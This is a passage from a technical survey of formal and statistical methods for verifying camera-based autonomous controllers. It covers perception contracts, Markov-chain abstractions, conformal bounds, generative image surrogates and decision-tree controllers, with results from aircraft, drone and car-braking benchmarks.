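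No contract can cover the unsafe images. LaneNet often fails when the car is near the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, and the controller then steers the car off the road. In those regions, the method has found a real fault in the system rather than a weakness in the proof.

### Automated landing, low sun and drone gates

If perception fails in some conditions, engineers can exclude those conditions from the guarantee. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated this for a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The brightness of the light and the angle of the sun vary.

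The algorithm samples images from all the lighting conditions and fits a contract that covers a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach given any estimates the contract allows. If some of these positions are outside the boxes, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which perception is worst, and fits a new contract. It stops when all the reachable positions are inside the boxes, or when it finds a group of starting positions from which the aircraft is certain to leave the boxes.

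After 12 rounds the algorithm had a contract that was sufficient for safety and covered 92.4% of the sampled estimates. The set of accepted lighting conditions had an irregular shape that a simple rule such as "land only in good light" would not have captured. With near-normal brightness and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with much dimmer surroundings, perception was reliable because the sun made up for the missing light.

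The researchers tested the result by simulating complete landings. All 30 landings in accepted conditions were safe, while eight of the ten in rejected conditions were unsafe. Thirty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

The proof covers a landing only if every estimate made during it is in the allowed set. In the 30 test landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates were outside the set, an average of nearly 14 per landing. Still, at most one landing left the computed range of positions. This suggests that the aircraft tolerates occasional violations, but the proof does not establish it.

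The 92.4% is also an estimate. To limit its error to ε with confidence 1 − δ, the researchers used

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this gives about 34,500, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the formula requires a contract that was fixed before anyone drew the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many of them the difference is probably small.

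In the second experiment, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in fog and dim light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li, Yang and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance. They reached 72.4%, so more than a quarter of the sampled estimates broke the contract. Even so, all 20 test flights in accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of the 20 in rejected conditions were unsafe.

Both results assume that the images seen in operation come from the same distribution as the samples. The samples varied in light and sun in one case and in fog and light in the other, so neither contract covers, say, a dirty lens or a repainted runway. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the landing system, extends contracts to stability, meaning that the aircraft converges on its intended path. It again uses them to find the conditions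 in which the system works.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state. During operation, the controller knows only the estimate, so it needs to invert the contract to get the set of true states that could have produced that estimate.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network to output such a set for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 centimetres wide. Most of the error arose because the camera was not synchronised with the system that tracked the quadcopter. The true position of the pad lay outside the network's set in less than 0.2% of test cases. A controller that used the whole set landed safely, while one that relied on the single estimate did not.

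Miao and colleagues used reversed contracts to correct perception in their CARLA driving scenarios, where neural perception had made 45 of 54 runs unsafe. Their correction works as follows:

1. The perception module estimates the car's heading, its distance from the lane centre and its distance to the car in front.
2. A second neural network, trained on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, generates a range of true states that could lie behind this estimate.
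3. A formula ranks these states by risk, mainly by how close the car is to the lane edge or to the car in front.
4. The controller acts as if the riskiest state were the true one.

If the camera estimates that the car in front is 20 metres away but the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23, the controller brakes as if it were 14 metres away. This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and the runs that were already safe stayed safe. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

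The accompanying theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always within the generated range. In tests, it was within the range 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to states outside the range. The controller evidently matters too, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method, while another method was safe in all 15 of its corrected runs.

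The theorem's second condition is that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking, because a car that brakes in time for an obstacle 14 metres away also stops in time for one at 20. It is less plausible for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, the right action for one edge takes it over the other. Pong has the same problem when the ball could be on either side of the paddle.

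### Turning error rates into a chance of failure

A contract treats all allowed errors alike, however rare they are, and gives no result when an error falls outside the allowed set. A probabilistic abstraction instead uses the frequency of each error to calculate how likely the system is to fail. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to TaxiNet, a network developed by Boeing that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline.

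They first reduced the possible states to 15, from five ranges of distance and three of heading, plus a failure state for an aircraft that has strayed too far. For each true state, they counted how often the network reported each of the 15 on a set of labelled images. Dividing by the total gives α(y | s), the probability of the estimate y in the true state s. The probability of moving from s to the next state s′ is then

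P(s, s′) = Σ α(y | s), summed over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′,

where g is the controller and f the laws of motion. In other words, it is the total probability of all the estimates that make the controller choose an action leading to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the next state depends only on the current one. Software can calculate exactly how likely the chain is to reach the failure state within a given number of steps.

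Earlier work used a single set of error rates for all images. Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones, because the network's heading estimate was right for 91% of the bright images and only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead in the dark, the network classified the aircraft as turned to one side more often (621 images) than it gave the correct answer (499 images).

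The next table gives the chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One set of error rates for all images | 30.7% |

An engineer who had only the last figure would overestimate the danger in daylight tenfold and underestimate it in the dark by almost half. Using a single set of rates amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from one step to the next, which does not happen on a real taxiway.

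The separate models have a similar weakness on a smaller scale. Within each lighting condition, the chain draws a new error at every step based only on the current state. Real errors often come in runs, for instance while a shadow stays in view, so several in a row are far more likely in practice than in the chain. Splitting the images into more conditions reduces this problem only if someone has identified the condition that causes the errors and collected enough images of it.

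The calculation also treats the measured frequencies as exact, so an error that never occurred in the images gets a probability of zero. Watson and colleagues advise caution with the figures because their model of the aircraft is so coarse.

### Adding confidence bounds and checking a new setting

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each error rate with a range. If an error occurs in 2 of 100 images, for example, the standard 95% range for its true rate is 0.2% to 7.0%. The verifier then assumes the worst combination of rates within these ranges. The result is a lower bound on the system's probability of success, which holds with a certain confidence in the data.

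One of their test systems was a version of the mountain-car task that König and colleagues used. One neural network estimated the car's position from a noisy image, and another controlled the car. The researchers divided the positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and collected 100 estimates in each. They could then guarantee, for two example starting states, that the car has at least a 99.91% probability of reaching the top within 200 steps. In both states, however, the car is already moving towards the top at or near full speed and needs only a few more steps, so the figure gives little information about the harder part of the task, building up speed.

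The confidence that all the ranges in the model are right at once may be well below 95%, because the published procedure divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells. The procedure also computes ranges only for perception errors that occurred at least once in the data, although an error absent from 100 images could still have a true rate of around 3%.

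The method's main advance is a check on whether the original error ranges still hold under new conditions. The researchers collect fresh data, work out which error rates are plausible under the new conditions, and calculate how likely these are to lie within the original ranges. They tested this on a simulated agent that moves to a target using a noisy position estimate. In four tests under the original conditions, the typical cell had a 65% to 78% probability of matching the original ranges. In ten tests with a large constant bias, the probability was zero, and the agent reached the target in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs.

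The check detected every large shift, but these are the easy cases. Peper, Miao and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. They also summarised each test by the median cell, because cells with few data points gave unreliably low values. Their theorem concerns the worst cell, but up to half of the cells can have a lower probability than the median. Although the mountain car used images, they did not test it on images from a changed setting.

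### Bounds from held-out errors

Conformal prediction is a general statistical method that turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. It needs no model of the perception module and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The module must be finished before the procedure starts, and the images must be new to it:

1. Run the module on n held-out images with known true states and record the size of each error.
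2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate α, such as 1%, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up. This is the bound.

With 999 images and a failure rate of 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error, so nine of the recorded errors are larger. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 1%. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error.

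Conformal prediction can also calibrate a set such as the one Sun and colleagues used for their quadcopter. Their theorem includes a term that grows with the number of weights in the network and becomes small only with a great deal of training data. Engineers could instead enlarge or shrink the sets until they cover the required share of held-out cases, whatever the size of the network.

However, the 99% is an average over all images. A bound can hold for 99% of images and still fail on every image that matters to the outcome of the game, like the detector in the previous section that lost the ball only just before it landed.

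### Why 99% per frame is not 99% per run

A safety proof that assumes a bound on perception error needs the bound to hold in every frame of a run. Suppose the error exceeds the bound in 1% of frames, and a run has 100 frames. Then 100 runs contain 10,000 frames, about 100 of them with a large error. The number of affected runs depends on how these errors are distributed:

| Distribution of the large errors | Runs with at least one |
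|---|---|
| All in the same run | 1% |
| Independent of one another | 63% |
| One in each run | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. If we don't know how errors cluster, the last row is the only safe assumption, and under it a 99% guarantee per frame gives no guarantee for the whole run.

Lin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of bound in a closed loop for a taxiing aircraft. Their 20-second safety proof allowed for 99.68% of the observed errors. If the camera delivered ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error larger than the bound.

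One remedy is to divide the permitted failure rate among the frames. If the limit is 1% per run of 100 frames, each frame gets 0.01%, and the 1% limit holds however the errors cluster. But this requires at least 9,999 held-out images, and with exactly that many, the error bound is the largest error among them.

The alternative is to treat each run as a single case. The engineers record 99 complete runs and note the largest error in each. The largest of these 99 errors bounds every error in the next run with a probability of at least 99%. This takes about the same number of images, 9,900, and errors within a run may depend on one another in any way. If the engineers have also proved the system safe for all errors up to that bound, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 99%.

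The recorded runs must come from the same system in the same conditions, with the controller acting on the module's estimates. A driver who keeps the car in the middle of the lane produces few images from the edge, where perception is often worst, so a new tree requires new runs. If the weather or the camera changes, the next run no longer belongs to the same population as the recorded ones, and the 99% figure is no longer justified.

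### Where a distilled tree would enter

The experiments in this section all used standard steering formulas, hand-designed flight controllers or neural networks as controllers, not distilled trees. The trees of Astorga and colleagues only describe allowed errors. But a distilled tree would fit into each calculation, in some ways more easily than a network.

For a perception contract, the tolerable error in a true state x is the distance from x to the nearest leaf whose action would take the system out of the invariant. This differs from the robustness radius of Bastani and colleagues only in ignoring leaves whose action is different but keeps the system in the invariant. Hsieh and colleagues convert each "if" in the controller's code into constraints for a solver, and a decision tree consists entirely of "if" statements. If the laws of motion are linear, the solver can handle each leaf separately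 by linear programming, which is fast and standard. The 31-node tree for toy Pong has only 16 leaves.

That tree's published proof would need some adaptation for the contract method, which requires a condition that every step preserves. The proof shows only that the ball returns within 40 steps. Alternatively, researchers could keep the proof and add an error to each of the tree's five inputs at each step. This would add 200 variables, and the solver could search for the largest error that still allows no counterexample. For the real Atari game, either option would require a model of the game's dynamics.

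In a probabilistic abstraction, the tree's leaves determine which errors matter. The probability of an action is the total probability of the estimates that fall into leaves with that action. Suppose the ball is one column to the right of the paddle, and the detector places it there in 80% of frames, two columns to the right in 12%, and to the left in 8%. A tree that only tests which side the ball is on moves the wrong way in 8% of frames, even though the detector is wrong in 20%.

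A conformal bound enters the proof as a single limit on perception error. In the simplified Pong example, the tree tolerates any error below 3 units. If the largest error in 99 recorded falls of the ball were 2.4 units, the player would catch the next reachable ball with a probability of at least 99%. If the detector lost the ball during one of those falls, the largest error would be unlimited and the bound useless. To reach 99%, the researchers would then need a new sample of at least 199 falls with no more than one such loss.

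## Can the loop from image to action be verified without symbolic features?

Researchers have verified such loops without needing accurate, named features between the image and the action, for small images and two to four state variables. But every proof uses a stand-in for part of the real system. One approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images. The other replaces the image-reading controller with small networks that read the state, and then allows for the difference between those networks and the controller.

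### Replacing the camera

In the deployed loop, s′ = f(s, T(h(g(s, e)))), the camera g is the part that nobody can write down as a formula. A perception surrogate is a generative model ĝ that takes its place. For a neural controller C that reads images, the loop becomes

s′ = f(s, C(ĝ(s, z))).

Here z is a short list of numbers, called latents, that describe whatever can vary in the image while the state stays the same, such as the lighting. The image is now an intermediate result inside one large function of s and z. A verifier can start with a box of states and latents and compute bounds on the next state, so nobody has to define the set of realistic images by hand.

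In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried this on the taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues later studied. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels and trained a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives the state, here the aircraft's sideways position and heading. Two more inputs, called latents, accounted for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline was in view. The verification tools could not handle this generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy it.

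The verification then divides the states into 16,384 cells and bounds the steering angle in each. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading is not too far off. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

These results hold only for images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This check showed that a generator they rejected left out large parts of the centreline dashes. It could not reveal conditions that were also missing from the training images.

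### The emergency-braking benchmark

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the idea to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance between them (up to 60 metres) and the car's speed (up to 30 metres per second). One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second turns this estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command, 20 times a second. The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each 60 centimetres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell is safe if the car provably stops in time from every state in it.

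Verifying one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even one where the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and almost at rest. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 centimetres per step, so a thin slice of its cell crosses into the next one. The verifier counts the whole of that next cell as reachable, including the edge closest to the obstacle, and the same thing happens at the following step. After about 100 steps, the calculated set reaches the obstacle.

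The remedy was to join two or three steps of the loop into one larger network and round to whole cells only at the end. Joining two steps allowed 384 cells to be proven safe, and joining three raised that to 2,669. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When Cai and colleagues limited the controller to ten actions a second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moves further between roundings. The slower controller was easier to certify even though it crashed from slightly more cells.

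### A renderer with a sun

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett changed both the surrogate and the verification procedure in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). The braking GAN has four latents between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say which weather or lighting that range covers. The new renderer for colour images has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

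Its first layer turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions, and three more stages double the resolution until it reaches 32 by 32. The sun's altitude z then adjusts each channel h of the result:

h → (1 + γ(z)) × h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear in z. The adjustment is the same at every position in a channel, which ties the layout of the scene to the state and leaves its appearance to the sun. During verification, the altitude may take any value at every step, so the proof covers more lighting sequences than a real drive could produce.

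The renderer has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour GAN, and took half a minute to train. On frames from simulated drives not used in its training, its root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. The comparison may favour the renderer, because its test frames came from the same simulated town as its training frames and the GAN's training images are unpublished.

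The verification procedure tries cheap methods first:

1. **Falsification.** The program simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents per cell. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. **Forward analysis.** For each remaining cell, it follows the set of reachable states step by step, as the verifiers for trees do. If the set is too large to prove safety, it tightens the approximations and splits the cell, usually into at most 36 parts.
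3. **Symbolic analysis.** It bounds several steps at once, much as Cai and colleagues did, to preserve the connections between them.
4. **Backward analysis.** It starts from the collision and calculates which earlier states could lead there. If the forward set at some intermediate step contains none of them, the car is safe.

The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells:

| Images and surrogate | Verifier | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
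|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new renderer | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The appendix by Cai and colleagues gives the 374 hours for the controller that acts ten times a second, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the safe grayscale cells and 4,216 of the safe colour cells, while symbolic analysis decided three in all. The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

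In most of the unsafe cells, no controller could stop the car in time. With the published constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about v²/15.9 metres to stop from speed v. By this calculation, the car is too close to stop in about 32% of the state space, while the unsafe cells make up 35%. The proof's 238 steps cover the whole episode, since even a car that never brakes would roll to a stop from top speed in that time.

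To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues had to change the controller. They replaced its original perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one, because current tools bound attention poorly. In a trial limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with a typical error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the attention network.

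### How far the guarantee reaches

A proof with a surrogate holds for the real system only as far as the surrogate matches the real camera. If the controller misjudges the distance on a real image but not on the generated one, the proof does not detect the error. The completely resolved grayscale benchmark is especially weak here because it uses the older GAN, whose images had roughly the right average brightness but lost the structure of the scene. The colour renderer is better, but it was trained on data from the CARLA simulator, and no theorem connects its images to a real camera's. Its single latent also does not cover conditions such as a wet road or a dirty lens.

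Pixel errors in a generated image matter only if they change the controller's action. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a surrogate partly to make the controller act the same on generated and real images. The surrogate generates 96 by 96 pixel images from the state alone, without latent variables. The verifier's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, but the surrogate generates only one image per state and so cannot represent changes in lighting. In a separate braking task, the simulated runs still differed from those with real CARLA frames by an average of 4.45% of the state range. Geng, Li and colleagues leave a statistical bound on this gap to future work.

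Adding state variables also makes verification harder. When the same researchers let the strength of the brakes and the car's basic deceleration vary as well, 56% of the starting region remained undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. The grayscale benchmark took about six minutes per cell on average. At that rate, a grid with 100 cells for each of four variables would need more than 10 million GPU-hours.

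### Replacing the controller

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, need no image generator in the proof. Their controllers read an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a velocity. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image controller from many starting states, and record the true state and the action at each step.
2. Train small networks to predict the action from the state, each for its own part of the starting region. Each has two layers of 20 neurons. Training also discourages abrupt changes in output, which would loosen the verifier's bounds.
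3. Calculate which states the system could reach if a small network were in control.
4. Measure how much the small network and the image controller differ in new runs, turn the measurements into a conformal bound, and enlarge the reachable sets to allow for it.
5. If the bound or the sets are too large, retrain the networks or divide the region further.

VIPER's tree replaces its oracle, but these small networks are used only in the proof, and the image controller still runs the real system.

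The researchers tested two ways of enlarging the sets. The trajectory-based way starts both systems in the same state, records the greatest distance between them at any step, and enlarges every reachable set by the bound on that distance. The action-based way compares the two controllers' actions and widens the range of possible actions at every step of the calculation. The worst difference can then recur at each step, so the sets usually grow much more.

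In both cases, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues used 60 runs per region and a 95% confidence level, so the bound is the third-largest difference. The table shows the share of safe starting cells that each method certified. "Statistics alone" applies conformal prediction directly to the image controller's runs.

| Benchmark | Steps | Small networks | Statistics alone | Trajectory-based | Action-based |
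|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 30 | 4 | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 60 | 10 | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 20 | 4 | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

Using several networks helped most on the pendulum, where a single network certified only 46.6% with the trajectory-based method and 6.0% with the action-based method. Each benchmark took about six hours.

On the mountain car, 2% of the cells that the trajectory-based method certified were unsafe. This is within the permitted 5%, but an ordinary proof would allow no errors. The safety labels used for comparison were also approximate, since a cell counted as safe if ten simulated runs from it succeeded.

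The theorem states that, with 95% probability, the enlarged sets contain every run of the image controller from the region. Conformal prediction supports only the weaker claim that the sets contain the next run from a randomly chosen starting state with at least 95% probability. A certified cell could therefore still contain a small group of bad starting states. As with other conformal bounds, a change in the camera or the lighting also invalidates the guarantee.

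### Could trees replace the small networks?

A tree could replace a small network in every step, because the comparison with the image controller requires only the student's actions. Existing verifiers can also check trees over more steps than the 20 in the cart-pole experiment. After further training, the cart-pole trees of König and colleagues had proofs covering at least 92.7 steps on average, although the starting regions and dynamics differed from those in that experiment. Alternatively, engineers could convert a trained network into a tree that behaves identically, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* describes.

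The difficulty is that a tree's action jumps at each threshold. Suppose a cart-pole controller can only push left (−1) or right (+1). Wherever the tree and the image controller disagree, their actions differ by 2. If three of the 60 runs contain even one disagreement, the action-based bound is 2, and the verifier has to allow both pushes at every step. Fidelity of 99.9% per step would not prevent this in long runs. The trajectory-based bound suits trees better, since one wrong push that the controller soon corrects may hardly move the pole.

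The controllers in *Bridging Dimensions* can output any force within a range. If the image controller uses the whole range from −1 to 1, a tree with 20 fixed actions must be off by at least 0.05 somewhere. Leaves with linear formulas, like those of Paleja and colleagues, would reduce this error. More leaves would too, but each additional leaf can split the reachable sets further.

Replacing the networks with a tree would give people something to read, but the tree would only approximate the networks. If the tree brakes at 20 metres and the image controller at 17, the bound can account for the difference in the proof, but the printed rule still doesn't match what the car does.

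### Where each design puts the assumption

All three designs have to compare something with real images at some point:

| Design | What has to hold in use | Reported cost | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree behind a perception module | the module's errors stay within the bound | under 5 seconds for the toy Pong proof; 40,000 sampled images for the landing contract | the rules that choose the action |
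| Perception surrogate | the generated images cover what the camera delivers | 1,043 GPU-hours for two state variables | a map of safe and unsafe states |
| Small state-based networks | the measured difference from the image controller still applies | about 6 hours per benchmark, plus 60 measured runs per region | a map of starting states certified as safe |

A perception module has to estimate the state accurately enough for the tree, and separating the two can reduce performance, as it did in Boxing. But engineers can test the estimates against measured positions, and a failed test identifies the faulty quantity. Error bounds on the estimates can also reflect where perception is worst. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) calculates separate bounds for different regions of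 the state space, which gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

The surrogate removes the need for accurate estimates, because the verifier calculates the action that follows from each generated image even when the estimate is wrong. But it requires a model of everything that can change the image. The small networks avoid that model by comparing actions or trajectories directly, but the guarantee is then statistical for the whole controller instead of only its perception. Both methods still need the true state of the real system during data collection, so positions still have to be measured.

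Engineers could also combine a surrogate with a tree. The braking controller passes an estimated distance and the true speed to its second network, which has layers of 400 and 300 units. If a tree replaced that network, a person could read from it the distances and speeds at which the car brakes. The verifier could then check the tree together with the perception network, without a separate bound on perception error, but the result would cover only generated images. Akinwande and colleagues did not test this arrangement.
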